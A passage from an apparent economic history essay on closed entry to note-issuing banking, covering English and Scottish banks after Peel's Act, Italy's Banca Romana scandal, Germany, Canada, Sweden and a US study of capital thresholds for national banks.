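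Banks began to give up their notes for other kinds of business. In 1865 Lloyds merged with another private bank, Moillet and Sons, and gave up an authorised issue of £38,816. The National Provincial Bank had the largest country issue, £422,371, and gave it up in 1866 to open for business in London. It asked for the annual compensation the Bank of England could pay to banks that surrendered their notes, but the Treasury's policy was to pay nothing to a bank that forfeited the right by its own action. The directors went ahead because they expected to earn more from London deposits.

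After this, the merger penalty deterred fewer and fewer banks. Ritson counts, from a Bank of England list, the English and Welsh banks of issue that other banks absorbed: only 10 from 1845 to 1859, then 17 in the 1860s, 27 in the 1880s and 55 in the 1890s. In 1896, twenty private banks combined to form Barclay & Company. The last private issuer, Fox, Fowler and Company of Somerset, joined Lloyds in 1921, which left the Bank of England as the only bank of issue in England and Wales, 77 years after Britain stopped licensing new ones.

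By 1920 five banks held about 80 per cent of English and Welsh deposits. Even if the five had been equal in size, their shares alone would give a concentration index of 1,280, slightly more than the figure for Scottish authorised notes after 1878. The two figures are not a basis for ranking the countries, because one measures deposits and the other authorised notes. But English deposit banking became this concentrated without a closed licence. Anyone could start a bank that issued no notes, and from 1857 the law made it easier to found one with many shareholders.

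Ritson attributes the English mergers to other causes. Large banks could withstand runs better, which mattered more after banks adopted limited liability in the 1880s, because shareholders' whole fortunes no longer backed the deposits. The decline of the domestic bill of exchange also made it harder for a bank in an industrial district to borrow from banks in farming districts through the London market. A bank with branches in both could move the money itself. These pressures did not come from the closed list, and in England the merger penalty had discouraged mergers.

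### The crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866

The government had to suspend the Act of 1844 three times in its first 22 years because of the way the Act divided the Bank of England. An Issue Department produced notes under the gold rule, and a Banking Department took deposits and made loans.

Suppose the Issue Department holds £14 million of securities and £9 million of gold, and has therefore issued £23 million of notes. The public holds £20 million of these, and the Banking Department keeps £3 million in reserve. Importers then withdraw £2 million from their deposits as notes and exchange them for gold to pay for foreign grain. The Issue Department must cancel those notes, and the reserve falls to £1 million. If frightened bankers now ask to borrow £4 million, the Banking Department can lend them only £1 million. The Issue Department still holds £7 million of gold, but the Banking Department may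 not use it. Once people learn that the reserve is nearly empty, everyone has a reason to borrow immediately.

The New York Fed concludes that the 1844 Bank Act severely limited the Bank of England's ability to contain the crisis of 1847 as lender of last resort, the institution that lends to sound borrowers in a panic when nobody else will. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, agree and call this an unintended consequence. Shakinovsky, in *The 1857 Financial Crisis and the Suspension of the 1844 Bank Act*, dates the second suspension of the Act to 12 November 1857. It was suspended a third time in 1866.

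The historian Charles Read argues that the Act also helped bring on crises. According to *The 1847 Crises* (Read, 2023), it forced the Bank to squeeze credit just as investors wanted capital for railways, merchants needed money for food imports, and the government was borrowing for famine relief in Ireland. Interest rates rose from 3 to 8 per cent in the ten months before the crisis of 1847, from 5.5 to 10 per cent between July and November 1857, and from 3 to 10 per cent in 1866. Read considers such shocks a partial cause of Britain's worst crises. In his chapter *The 1857–1858 Crisis* (2023), he also points to a sudden halt in international capital flows.

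Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor and banker, wrote in *Lombard Street* that because the Act regulated the currency automatically, many people inferred that the Bank of England no longer had any public responsibility. Even the Bank's directors disagreed about their duty to the market during the panic of 1866.

According to the New York Fed, the Act's supporters recognised that it might limit the Bank's discretion in a crisis, but they aimed to prevent crises by restricting the creation of money. They could point to England's severe panics of 1825 and 1837, before the Act. Ritson, who thinks the banking school was right about cheques, accepts that the gold rules may have made British notes "unassailably secure". The danger moved to deposits, which the Act did not restrict.

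Read (2023), in *The Fading Away of Crises After 1866*, shows that the Bank of England began to watch its reserves closely and to change its interest rate promptly in small steps. Britain then avoided major crises, although the 1844 Act remained in force. It seems that the Act made the Bank's mistakes much more damaging, but that a better-run Bank could avoid major crises under it.

These crises are weak evidence about the effects of closing an industry to newcomers. They arose from the gold rule for the Bank of England, which Parliament could have imposed while leaving entry open. Sir John Hay, a member of Parliament, proposed something close to this for Scotland in the early 1860s. His bill, recorded in Hansard, would have let new banks issue notes fully backed by gold. Those notes would not have increased the uncovered circulation that worried Peel. Closing the list went further than the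 currency school's theory required, and its more obvious purpose was to reward the incumbents for accepting the ceiling.

### Two large Scottish failures

The Scottish record after 1844 is a better test, because Scottish banks issued most of the country's notes and faced no penalty for merging. Two banks failed in the 34 years to 1878. The number of banks fell from 19 to 11 in that time, so the failure rate was between about three and five per thousand banks a year. All the rates for the open period in the previous section were higher, ranging from 7.29 to 13.28 per thousand.

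A failure rate based on two banks is unreliable, and the banks that failed were not small. The Western Bank, which had the third-largest note circulation in Scotland in 1846, about 12 per cent of the total, collapsed in 1857, the year of an international crisis. Adam Black, the member for Edinburgh, opposed Hay's bill partly by boasting that the Scottish public had not lost a pound through bank failures since 1845, while 36 English banks had failed to meet their debts. The Western's shareholders had paid its creditors. Unlimited liability protected creditors more than the closed list did, since the Ayr Bank's shareholders had also paid its debts when entry was open.

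Protection from new note issuers did not make the managers of the City of Glasgow Bank careful, and the bank's failure in 1878 ruined many of its shareholders. George Anderson, a Glasgow member who wanted to end the note monopoly, told the Commons in the 1880s that somebody had tampered with the bank's gold, according to Hansard. The remaining gold went to all creditors, because the Act of 1845 required banks to hold coin for notes above their authorized limit but did not reserve it for noteholders.

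Kerr nevertheless thought the Act had been good for Scotland. It ended what he called the needless formation of new banks, and its merger provisions helped eliminate small and weak ones. He also noted that the note exchange already prevented over-issue and that well-run banks would have held coin anyway, so his case rests mainly on having fewer and larger banks. Scotland had already been moving in that direction before 1844, while new banks could still enter.

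### Could a bank compete in Scotland without notes?

The ban applied only to notes, so anybody could still legally open a Scottish bank that took deposits and made loans. Black told the Commons that free trade in banking was "at present complete". If he was right, something other than the ban must explain why no new banks opened after 1844.

Hay called it "all but impossible" to run a bank in Scotland without notes, and Kerr and Easton reported the same belief later in the century. Anderson argued that the real profit from notes was in the branches, which still kept unissued notes in their tills instead of coin. A newcomer without notes that opened fifty branches and kept £2,000 in each till would tie up £100,000 in coin or other banks' notes, which at 4 per cent would cost it £4,000 a year. The profit on notes in the public's hands cannot explain the difficulty, since Easton puts it at about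 2s. 6d. per £100, or less than £9,000 a year on the whole Scottish circulation in 1895.

£4,000 would handicap a large bank but not keep it out. Anderson's figures imply that the ten banks of the 1880s held an average of £8 million in deposits. But a newcomer would have to pay for its tills before it had many depositors. Scots also preferred £1 notes to gold sovereigns, so the newcomer would need notes every day and would have to get them from its rivals. Hay pointed out that it would have to leave gold with them in exchange, and said this amounted to letting them hold its customers' money.

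England had the same ban on new issuers but no notes below £5. Anderson said the lack of small notes explained why the monopoly of notes had not become a monopoly of banking there. In Hansard's report of another debate, the argument extends to Ireland, where few new banks had opened since 1845. This pattern is consistent with small notes having mattered, but the evidence is weakened by Archibald Orr-Ewing's reply in the Commons that very few new banks had opened in England recently either. He thought the old Scottish banks did their work so well that they left no opening for new ones.

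Scotland's dense branch network gives Orr-Ewing some support. According to Black, Scotland had one bank office for every 4,822 people in the early 1860s, compared with one for every 14,271 in England. A newcomer would have had to win customers from banks already in the village. Anderson himself admitted that a new bank would struggle even if it could issue notes, because the existing banks would boycott it. The lack of entrants therefore probably had several causes, and the ban on notes need not have been decisive by itself. But the dense branches had not stopped newcomers in the 1830s, and entry ended abruptly when the law changed, so the ban very likely had more than a minor effect.

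Closure cannot explain the whole fall from nineteen banks to ten. Scottish banks were already merging, and English deposit banks later merged on a larger scale without a closed list. With open entry, Scotland would probably still have had a few large banks, plus some younger ones that might have grown to challenge them. There is no way to tell how many of the younger banks would have survived.

### What the incumbents did with their protection

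Anderson and Orr-Ewing agreed that Scottish borrowers usually paid more than borrowers in London. Anderson blamed the monopoly. He said the banks had more deposits than they could use at home, lent the surplus cheaply in London and made up the difference by charging Scottish traders more. Orr-Ewing thought the price was fair. He estimated the extra cost at a quarter or half of one per cent in good times, and said that in return Scottish banks kept lending in a panic, at rates 1 to 3 points below London's peak. If both men were right about the facts, Scottish traders were in effect paying for insurance against losing credit in a panic. Neither offered evidence that an open industry would have charged more for this insurance or failed to provide it.

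The protection also became difficult to remove. Anderson said the banks had told the Treasury it had no power to take away their right of issue, though Parliament had created that right only a generation earlier. His bill stated that no new issuer would acquire a vested interest, to prevent the same claim from arising again.

English and Scottish banks also used the law against each other. Scottish banks began to open offices in London in 1864 without giving up their notes, which an English bank of issue could not do. When the Clydesdale Bank opened three branches in Cumberland in 1874, English bankers protested that they could not retaliate, since a bank without notes had no chance in Scotland. Goschen introduced a bill to make Scottish banks choose between their notes and their English branches. The bill lapsed, but Ritson believes the threat was enough to keep the Scots out of the English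 provinces, apart from those Cumberland branches. The ban on new banks of issue thus made existing banks, the most capable potential competitors, wary of entering each other's territory.

English banks finally entered Scotland in 1919 by buying Scottish banks. Barclays bought the British Linen Bank, and within weeks the London City and Midland Bank announced a similar arrangement with the Clydesdale. Barclays ran the British Linen as a separate company because absorbing it would have ended its right to issue notes. This suggests the right was still worth keeping, although Barclays was also buying branches and customers that a new bank would have needed years to acquire. Eight Scottish banks of issue remained in 1945 (The Gazette, 1945), and three survive today.

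## Few banks of issue in Italy, Germany, Canada and Sweden, 1870 to the 1930s

Thirty years after Peel's Act, Italy also stopped admitting new banks of issue. It had six, and within two decades one of them had nearly twice as many notes in circulation as the law allowed. Germany stopped admitting new banks of issue at about the same time as Italy, and most of its existing ones soon stopped issuing notes. Canada and Sweden kept granting charters, but founders or shareholders had to accept demanding terms.

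### Italy gives six banks the sole right of issue

The states that merged into the Kingdom of Italy brought their own banks, five of which could issue notes in lire. The annexation of Rome in 1870 added a sixth. The government had suspended the conversion of notes into coin in 1866, while it borrowed for a war with Austria. Alberto Mingardi, in a chapter of Dowd, describes how coins then went abroad and small change ran short. Shopkeepers, town councils and cooperative banks began to print their own small notes, and the country may have had about 1,000 such issuers. Pani (2017), in *Crisis and Reform*, puts the circulation of unauthorised banks at 37 million lire at its peak in 1872, about 3 per cent of the total.

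A bill of 1870 would have brought these issuers under common rules while leaving entry free, but it failed in parliament. The law of 1874 instead gave the six existing banks the sole right to issue notes, capped each bank's circulation and required a reserve of one third. As in Britain, the closure covered only notes, and by 1890 Italy had about 1,100 banks, savings banks and credit unions. Pani's figures imply that the largest of the six, the Banca Nazionale nel Regno d'Italia, held about 55 per cent of their combined assets around 1890. That share alone gives a concentration index of roughly 3,000.

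The law contained two checks on over-issue, and neither worked. One was a monthly exchange in which the six banks were supposed to return the notes they had collected from one another and settle the difference, as Scottish banks had long done. The Italian banks largely ignored the rule, or governments suspended it. Strict settlement would have favoured the Banca Nazionale, which usually held more of its rivals' notes than they held of its own.

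The other check was supervision by the Ministry of Agriculture, Industry and Trade, which could demand documents and send inspectors without warning. The banks also had to publish accounts every ten days. But the law set no penalties, the banks often failed to submit their accounts, and no inspector visited any of the six between 1880 and 1889. Many economists of the time opposed inspection on principle, because they thought it would make the banks' customers less watchful.

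### How Banca Romana issued too many notes

Pani's estimates show why an issuing bank would want to exceed its limit. The bank paid a tax of less than 1 per cent on its notes and, even after setting aside the reserve, earned more than 3 per cent by lending them. At that margin of over 2 per cent, an extra 25 million lire of notes would bring in more than 500,000 lire a year, as long as the borrowers paid.

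From 1883, when Italy made its notes convertible again, foreign capital flowed in and much of it went into property. The price of land just outside one of Rome's gates rose from 3 lire a square metre in 1882 to 32 in 1887. Banca Romana dominated lending in the capital. Its governor from 1881, Bernardo Tanlongo, lent to builders, politicians, officials and journalists, often without security or a firm repayment date. Politicians had reason to borrow from him because an extension of the vote in 1882 had made election campaigns more expensive.

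Tanlongo paid for these loans by printing notes, and he invented deposits in the bank's books to hide the excess. The bank's capital fell from 33 per cent of its note circulation in 1882 to 13 per cent in 1892.

The property boom ended after 1887, when Italy began a trade war with France and French investors withdrew their money. The government was supposed to restrain the six issuing banks, but it feared mass unemployment in Rome and pressed them to rescue failing builders and lenders with more loans. In return, it overlooked breaches of the limits on note issue or legalised them afterwards.

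### The inspection that the government kept quiet

In April 1889 the minister responsible finally ordered an inquiry into all six banks. Senator Giacomo Alvisi led it, with help from a Treasury official, Gustavo Biagini. They found that Banca Romana had issued 25 million lire of notes above the limit. They also found 9 million lire missing from its cash, which the bank had replaced with notes it printed but did not record. The governor had borrowed 1.2 million lire from the bank, and the chairman of its internal auditors had borrowed 3 million.

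Tanlongo denied everything. Before the inspectors returned, he borrowed enough from a branch of the Banca Nazionale to make the cash look complete. A ministry official wrote a second, much more favourable report, which the minister cited as his reason for not sending Alvisi's findings to Parliament. In 1891 another prime minister classified the findings as a state secret, saying they might damage public confidence.

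The bank became much worse while the report was secret. Tanlongo lent even more to powerful people and ordered 41 million lire of duplicate notes from a London printer, though an employee noticed them before they reached the public. In 1892 the bank opened branches in Milan and Venice. That November the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, nominated Tanlongo to the Senate, two months after borrowing 70,000 lire from the bank.

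The secret came out largely by accident. Alvisi died in November 1892 and left a copy of his report with a group of opposition economists. The next month the government asked Parliament to extend the six banks' privilege for six years, and Napoleone Colajanni, a deputy who belonged to the group, revealed the report's contents during the debate. A new inquiry found that Banca Romana had issued 137 million lire of notes, 65 million above its limit, and that 28.6 million was missing from its cash. The police arrested Tanlongo in January 1893. A court acquitted him and all his co-defendants the following year, after some of the documents had disappeared.

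### How having only six banks affected supervision

The six banks were easy to supervise in one sense, since inspectors found the illegal notes on their first visit. Ministers then failed to respond properly, and the small number of banks contributed to that failure.

Because there were so few issuers, ministers could argue that exposing problems at one would endanger them all. The public seems to have assumed that the government would stand behind any note it had made legal tender. Pani doubts that Banca Romana was as important as its defenders claimed. At its peak it had issued less than 8 per cent of Italy's notes, and he suspects that politicians with a stake in the bank exaggerated the danger.

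The privilege also gave the banks a reason to buy political support, because Parliament had to keep renewing it. According to Pani, the six lobbied to preserve several banks of issue and keep newcomers out. He lists five bills to reorganise them between 1883 and 1892, none of which Parliament discussed. A parliamentary committee later found that two journalists had taken money from Banca Romana to write in favour of several banks of issue. One deputy who was behind on a loan from the bank had sat on the committee examining a reform bill. Another had kept borrowing from it while he was a junior minister in the department that supervised it.

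The Banca Romana case is the best historical evidence for the critics' claim that closing an industry to new entrants can corrupt its regulator. It does not prove that closure caused the bank's failure, because the other five banks of issue held the same privilege and survived, although inspectors found irregularities at some of them too. Pani mostly blames Tanlongo's political network, which depended on the bank being in Rome. Italy's boom and slump also had wider causes, since Argentina and Australia went through similar booms and slumps in the same years.

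It is also unclear whether new banks would have helped. A newcomer restrains an existing issuer by collecting its notes and demanding payment, and Italian banks had stopped doing this reliably. After 1887 they also obstructed anyone who wanted coin, and in 1892 a court in Turin upheld their right to do so. Under those conditions, new banks might simply have issued more bad notes.

### The law of 1893 and its cost

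The law of August 1893 merged the Banca Nazionale with two Tuscan issuers to form the Bank of Italy, which had to liquidate Banca Romana and honour its debts. The Banco di Napoli and the Banco di Sicilia kept the right to issue notes, under strict limits, until 1926. The number of banks of issue fell from six in 1874 to three in 1894 and one in 1926.

Banca Romana's noteholders and depositors lost nothing. Pani estimates the bank's losses at about 50 to 80 million lire, against capital of 15 million. Its shareholders lost that capital, and the shareholders of the Bank of Italy and the taxpayers covered the rest. He thinks the taxpayers' share was at least a fifth and probably more than a quarter, but it is hard to measure because the government paid it by reducing the Bank of Italy's taxes.

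One failure among six banks in nineteen years is a rate of about 9 failures per thousand banks a year, close to some of the estimates for Scotland under open entry. A rate based on one failure means little. The official record was also more than three years late in showing this one, since the bank was already insolvent in 1889 according to Alvisi's findings.

Closing the note issue did not prevent an industry-wide crisis either. Soon after the new law passed, a flight of capital brought down two of the largest commercial banks, neither of which issued notes. Growth was much faster from the late 1890s, and the Bank of Italy gradually became a central bank. But the reform also set deadlines for inspections and increased penalties, so one cannot credit the improvement to the smaller number of issuers.

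### Germany makes the privilege less valuable

Before unification, each German state licensed its own banks of issue. The National Monetary Commission's *The Reichsbank 1876-1900* (1910), a translation of the German central bank's anniversary history, counts 31. A law of March 1870 ended the states' power to create more, but did not apply in the southern states until January 1872. This advance notice led Württemberg and Baden, which had no bank of issue, to found one each just before the deadline.

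The Bank Act of 1875 turned the Prussian Bank into the Reichsbank, a central bank for the whole German Empire, and left 32 private banks of issue alongside it. Legislators ruled out abolishing the private banks' rights, which they regarded as fairly acquired, and made them less profitable instead.

Each bank could issue notes up to the value of its cash plus a quota, and it paid a tax of 5 per cent a year on anything above that. A bank with a quota of 3 million marks and 2 million in cash could therefore issue 5 million marks of notes untaxed. If it issued another million to buy bills yielding 4 per cent, it would earn 40,000 marks a year and pay 50,000 in tax. The extra million would be profitable only if interest rates rose above 5 per cent, and at 6 per cent it would earn just 10,000 marks after tax. Unlike England's fixed limit, the tax let banks issue more notes in a panic, but it gave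 private banks little reason to exceed their quotas at other times.

A private bank also had to choose whether to stay within the state that had licensed it. To operate more widely, it had to keep a reserve of one-third of its notes, back the rest with sound commercial bills, and accept that the government could revoke its right of issue in 1891 and every ten years after that. Alternatively, it could cut its notes to the amount of its paid-up capital, but The Spectator remarked in February 1875 that this would leave an issue hardly worth keeping.

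Twelve of the 32 banks gave up issuing notes before the Act came into force. Seventeen eventually complied with the optional conditions, and according to Chest of Books' *The Banking System Of The German Empire*, eight of these were still issuing notes in 1891 and six in 1900. The Bank of Braunschweig, which never complied, was the seventh private issuer in 1900. Four private issuers remained in 1910.

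The tax was only one reason banks stopped issuing notes. The new rules confined many issuers mainly to buying bills and lending against collateral, which was profitable only for large banks. Banks could also no longer issue notes below 100 marks, which had been attractive because people seldom redeemed them. The Reichsbank was also opening branches all over Germany. A private bank that gave up its notes could concentrate on deposits, where the Act did not restrict it. Several Prussian banks had no choice, because the Prussian government refused to renew their right to issue notes when it expired.

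Every quota that lapsed went in full to the Reichsbank, so the surviving private banks gained nothing when a rival left. The Reichsbank's share of the original total of 385 million marks rose from 65 to 76 per cent, which alone raises the minimum concentration index for these quotas from 4,200 to 5,800. The private banks also competed less on price. In 1887 they agreed not to lend below the Reichsbank's rate whenever it warned that gold was leaving the country, and a law of 1899 tied their rates to the Reichsbank's more formally.

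The National Monetary Commission's volume says banks left the list because they gave up issuing notes or lost their licences, and it mentions no insolvencies. The Reichsbank had an obvious interest in presenting its rivals' decline as orderly. A bank that stopped issuing notes could also keep taking deposits and fail later without appearing in the count. The German record is therefore good evidence that a state can wind down a closed list without a crisis among the issuers, but weaker evidence that German banking as a whole was safe.

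### Canada, where the licence was costly and branches were free

Canada never closed banking to new entrants in this period. From 1871 a new bank needed a federal charter and a high minimum capital, but Parliament did not fix the number of charters. A chartered bank could open branches anywhere in the country. Mergers and failures outnumbered new banks, so the total fell, and those that remained were large. None failed in the Depression of the 1930s, while thousands of small banks failed in the United States.

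Branching is a simpler explanation for this than the small number of charters. As in Scotland, a bank with branches in many places could survive a slump in one of them. Banca Romana was also one of very few licensed banks, but its fortunes depended on property in one city. The two causes are hard to separate completely because branching itself reduces the number of banks. A country has room for only so many nationwide networks, and small local banks often prefer to sell to one of them. Even with no minimum capital requirement, Canada might have ended up with few banks.

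Economists also disagree about how sound the Canadian banks were. Kryzanowski and Roberts (1993), in *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922–1940*, argued that many of them would have been insolvent in the 1930s if they had valued their assets at market prices. They attributed the banks' survival to the authorities' tolerance of generous valuations and the public's expectation that the government would back the banks. Carr, Mathewson and Quigley (1995), in *Stability in the Absence of Deposit Insurance*, disagreed, arguing that the banks were solvent and that depositors had little reason to expect a guarantee, since people had lost money in earlier failures.

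If Kryzanowski and Roberts are right, having few banks may have helped because a government can quietly support ten large banks through a slump, but not thousands of small ones. Italian ministers had also kept quiet about a weak bank, with disastrous results. Delay can save a bank whose assets will recover with the economy, but Tanlongo's borrowers were never likely to repay.

Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008 (or in 1930, or 1907, or . . .)?*, trace the contrast between Canadian and American banking to the level of government that controlled it. Canada's constitution gave banking to the federal government, which produced a few large banks with many branches and, in time, a single strong regulator. American states chartered their own banks and protected them from outsiders, which left the country with many small banks. Treating concentration,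 branching and unified regulation as parts of one system explains the contrast well, but it also means the argument cannot show that limiting the number of charters would make banks safer where branching is restricted.

### Sweden's private banks and unlimited liability

Sweden's private *enskilda* banks issued notes alongside the state-owned Riksbank from the 1830s until the early twentieth century. They needed a charter from the Crown, and their shareholders had unlimited liability. None of them failed, and Lars Jonung tries to explain why in his chapter in Dowd.

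Unlimited liability could account for some of that record. Banca Romana had 15,000 shares of 1,000 lire each. If it lost about 65 million lire, its creditors would have been short by 50 million after the capital was gone, and under unlimited liability they could have demanded roughly 3,300 lire more per share. Shareholders facing a bill that large would have had good reason to ask why the governor made every decision himself. Instead, they lost only what they had invested, and the two deputies on the bank's board failed to look closely at what he was doing.

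Still, unlimited liability did not save the English country banks or the City of Glasgow Bank. Whether it prevents failures depends partly on how well shareholders can watch the managers. Unlimited liability may partly explain Sweden's lack of bank failures, which others might credit to the small number of banks, but one country's record is not enough to determine how much.

### The four countries compared

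| Country | Entry rule | Shareholders' liability | Supervision | Concentration | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1874–93 | Closed to all but six banks | Banca Romana's shareholders lost only their capital | By a ministry, with no inspections from 1880 to 1889 | Six issuers, the largest with about 55% of their assets | One, which the government concealed for over three years |
| Germany, 1876–1900 | New issuers only by imperial law; lapsed quotas went to the Reichsbank | Depended on each bank's statutes | Accounts published four times a month; most rights revocable from 1891 | Private issuers fell from 32 before the Act to seven; Reichsbank's quota rose from 65% to 76% | None given as a reason for leaving |
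| Canada, 1871 to the 1930s | Open, with a federal charter and high minimum capital | Shareholders could have to pay the value of their shares a second time | No federal inspector until the 1920s | Falling number of large banks with nationwide branches | Some before the Depression, none during it |
| Sweden, 1830s to early 1900s | Crown charter | Unlimited | Through the charter | Private banks alongside the Riksbank | None among the private note banks |

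Closure and stability did not consistently occur together in these cases. Italy and Germany both closed their lists of note-issuing banks in the 1870s, but a large issuer collapsed only in Italy. Canada and Sweden had good stability records without fixing the number of banks. Concentration does not explain the difference between Italy and Germany either, because the note issue was highly concentrated in both.

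The clearest difference between the two closed lists is whether anyone made the banks redeem their notes. The Reichsbank had to accept the notes of private banks that complied with the Act, and it could then only present them for redemption or use them in payments to the issuing bank or in that bank's home town. A German bank that issued too many notes would therefore soon have had to redeem them, while Banca Romana's notes could pile up in other banks' vaults. German issuers also knew that they could lose their privilege in 1891, whereas Italy's six had secured one extension after another.

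## American bank charters and the price of entry, 1837 to 1914

In the early United States, founding a bank usually took a charter, an act of the state legislature that set the bank's capital and let it issue notes. Legislators did not fix the number of charters, but they could refuse one for any reason. From 1837 states began to replace this system with open licences, which were available to any applicant who met published conditions. In 1863 Congress added an open federal licence, which cost more in larger towns. Because that cost jumped at 6,000 inhabitants, economists can measure how existing banks behave when entry becomes more expensive.

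### Charters as political favours

A bank charter was worth more if the legislature refused other applicants, so legislators could ask for something in return for granting one. Some states demanded cash or shares, and others made the bank lend to the state or help pay for a canal. Founders who expected a refusal sometimes hid their plans. In 1799 Aaron Burr obtained a New York charter for a company to supply Manhattan with water. A clause let it put spare capital to other uses, and the company opened a bank the same year.

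Carlson and colleagues, drawing partly on Anna Schwartz's history of early banking in Philadelphia, describe applicants bribing officials to let them in and incumbents bribing officials to keep them out. This could happen wherever officials chose the terms of entry, and some states still let them do so long after legislatures had stopped voting on each bank. Late in the century, regulators in Connecticut, Delaware, Kentucky, Maine, New Hampshire and Rhode Island could still decide how much capital a new state bank needed. Even without a legal cap on the number of banks, an incumbent there could keep newcomers out if it persuaded the regulator to require more capital than they could raise.

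### Free banking and its failures

Michigan passed the first free-banking law in 1837, New York followed in 1838, and more than a dozen other states had copied them by the Civil War. These laws let anyone who met the conditions open a bank. Howard Bodenhorn's *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (2006) treats the change as a reform of the old chartering politics.

The main condition was that a bank had to cover its notes by buying state government bonds, according to Liberty Street Economics. The bank typically left the bonds with a state official, who would sell them and pay the noteholders if the bank stopped redeeming its notes.

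Suppose a bank deposits bonds with a face value of $100,000 and issues $100,000 of notes. If the bonds fall to 80 per cent of face value, selling them raises only $80,000. Noteholders then lose 20 cents on the dollar unless the bank has other assets to cover the shortfall.

The same rule could reward fraud if the state accepted bonds at face value when the market price was lower. A founder could buy $100,000 of bonds for $80,000, exchange them for $100,000 of notes, spend the notes and disappear with a profit of $20,000. People called such banks wildcats, supposedly because they kept their offices in remote places where wildcats lived, so that few people would come to redeem the notes.

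Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber, in *The causes of free bank failures* (1984), attribute most of the failures to falling bond prices rather than to wildcat banking, which older histories emphasized. They had earlier found that about half the free banks in four states closed, but that fewer than a third of those closures cost noteholders anything. In many of the other closures, the owners gave up an unprofitable business. The timing of failures also supports the bond explanation. When the southern states seceded in 1861, the prices of their bonds collapsed, and many banks in Illinois and Wisconsin that had backed their notes with those bonds failed.

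If Rolnick and Weber are right, much of the damage came from a condition of the licence that made every bank in a state hold similar bonds. A law could have let anyone open a bank without that condition. Ager and Spargoli compared states and found more banks, higher output and more failures after entry opened. But the laws they studied usually introduced free entry and the bond rule together, so it is hard to say how many of the extra failures came from competition.

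### The National Bank Acts

The federal government needed to sell bonds to pay for the Civil War, so Congress passed the National Currency Act in 1863 and the National Bank Act in 1864. The acts let banks take a federal charter and issue notes backed by federal bonds. Congress also taxed state bank notes heavily, which pushed many state banks to convert. The new system kept entry open, and it removed the main weakness of free banking because federal bonds proved much safer than those of the southern states.

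Congress at first restricted the licence by capping total national bank notes at $300 million. It raised the cap by $54 million in 1870 and abolished it in 1875. Before then, a new bank could get a federal charter, but it might get few or no notes if its state had used up its share of the total. The cap favoured early applicants, much as Peel's authorised issues did, although it did not name the banks that could issue.

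The minimum capital requirement lasted longer. Founders had to put in $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a town of up to 50,000, and $200,000 in a larger one. The 6,000 threshold seems to have been a political compromise, since one early bill proposed $50,000 everywhere and another set the threshold at 10,000. In 1900 Congress lowered the minimum to $25,000 for towns with fewer than 3,000 people.

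The minimum capital requirements limited who could open a bank but not how much a bank could borrow. A bank with $50,000 of capital could take as many deposits as the public would give it. John Jay Knox, the federal official in charge of national banks, defended the requirement in 1876 partly as protection for existing banks. He argued that small new banks in large cities tended "to weaken those already organized" and to make them all less profitable. The rule did hold founders back, since more than two-thirds of new national banks opened with exactly the minimum.

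Even so, the number of national banks grew from about 1,700 in 1871 to about 3,700 in 1891. Unlike Canadian banks, each national bank could have only one office, so many small towns still had little competition.

### How the 6,000 line works as an experiment

Carlson, Correia and Luck used the link between the capital rule and the census to separate the effect of competition from that of local prosperity. Each published census set a town's legal population for the next ten years. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 inhabitants in 1870 and 7,094 in 1880, so founding a national bank there required $50,000 in capital before the 1880 count was published and $100,000 afterwards.

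A bank already operating in Charlotte with $50,000 in capital did not have to raise more. If incumbents had also had to double their capital, nobody could tell whether they became more careful because they faced fewer rivals or because their owners had more money at stake.

The study starts with towns that had at least one national bank and fewer than 6,000 people at the previous census. It then compares those that crossed the line at the next census with those that stayed below it. Charlotte had grown unusually fast, and fast-growing towns may differ from others in many ways, so the comparison concentrates on towns close to the line. A town of 6,100 and one of 5,900 should be much alike, and chance largely decides which of them has to follow the stricter rule. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In its simplest form, the equation for the number of new banks is:

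new banks = a + b × above + c × (population − 6,000) + d × above × (population − 6,000)

"Above" equals 1 for towns with more than 6,000 people and 0 for others. The terms with c and d let the number of new banks rise or fall gradually with population, at different rates on each side of the threshold. The number b is the jump in new banks at 6,000 people. If the number of new banks only rose gradually with town size, c and d would capture that and b would be close to zero.

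Carlson and colleagues combined the national banks' yearly accounts with figures from the 1870, 1880 and 1890 censuses, railway maps and a bankers' directory that listed state banks. They left out the former Confederate states in the first decade because the census counts there were unreliable. More than 95 per cent of the towns had only one or two national banks, so the study mostly measures the effects of possible entry by a second or third bank.

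They also checked whether the line was arbitrary enough for the design. Incumbent banks would have gained from a census count inflated to just over 6,000, but there was no surplus of towns just above the line. When they moved the line to other populations between 4,000 and 8,000, the drop in new banks appeared only near 6,000. Towns within 1,000 people of the line had similar numbers of banks, railway access and past growth in lending, though those just above it tended to be in counties with fewer farms.

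### Fewer entrants, less lending and fewer failures

The final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) reran its computations in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”*. Their main results are below. The ranges reflect different ways of choosing and weighting the towns near the line.

| Outcome in the ten years after a census | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of the higher capital requirement |
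|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.28 fewer |
| Growth of an incumbent's loans | 27% | 12 to 16 points lower |
| Growth of an incumbent's deposits | 51% | 11 to 13 points lower |
| Incumbents that failed | 4% | 7 to 9 points lower |
| Incumbents holding much property seized from borrowers | 7% | 8 points lower |
| Incumbents' own capital relative to loans | 59% | 10 to 12 points higher |
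| Farm output per person in the county | $63 | $9 to $12 lower |
| Manufacturing capital per person in the county (1880 and 1890 censuses only) | $99 | $23 to $29 lower |

Doubling the capital requirement kept out about one new national bank for every four towns. This was a large reduction, since the graphs in the 2019 version show that towns just below the line gained about 0.35 national banks in a decade, compared with about 0.1 for towns just above it. State banks did not replace the missing national banks, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small change in the number of state banks in either direction.

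Incumbents in the protected towns lent more slowly and took fewer deposits. They seem to have chosen safer borrowers, since they less often ended up with property seized from people who could not repay. They also held more capital against their loans. But they held no more cash relative to loans, and they relied on emergency borrowing about as often as other banks.

The fall in failures is the most important result for the dispute over closing an industry, and it fits the theory of charter value. The period included the severe panics of 1873 and 1893, and there was no deposit insurance or central bank to rescue a careless lender. Hope of government help therefore probably explains little of why protected banks survived these panics.

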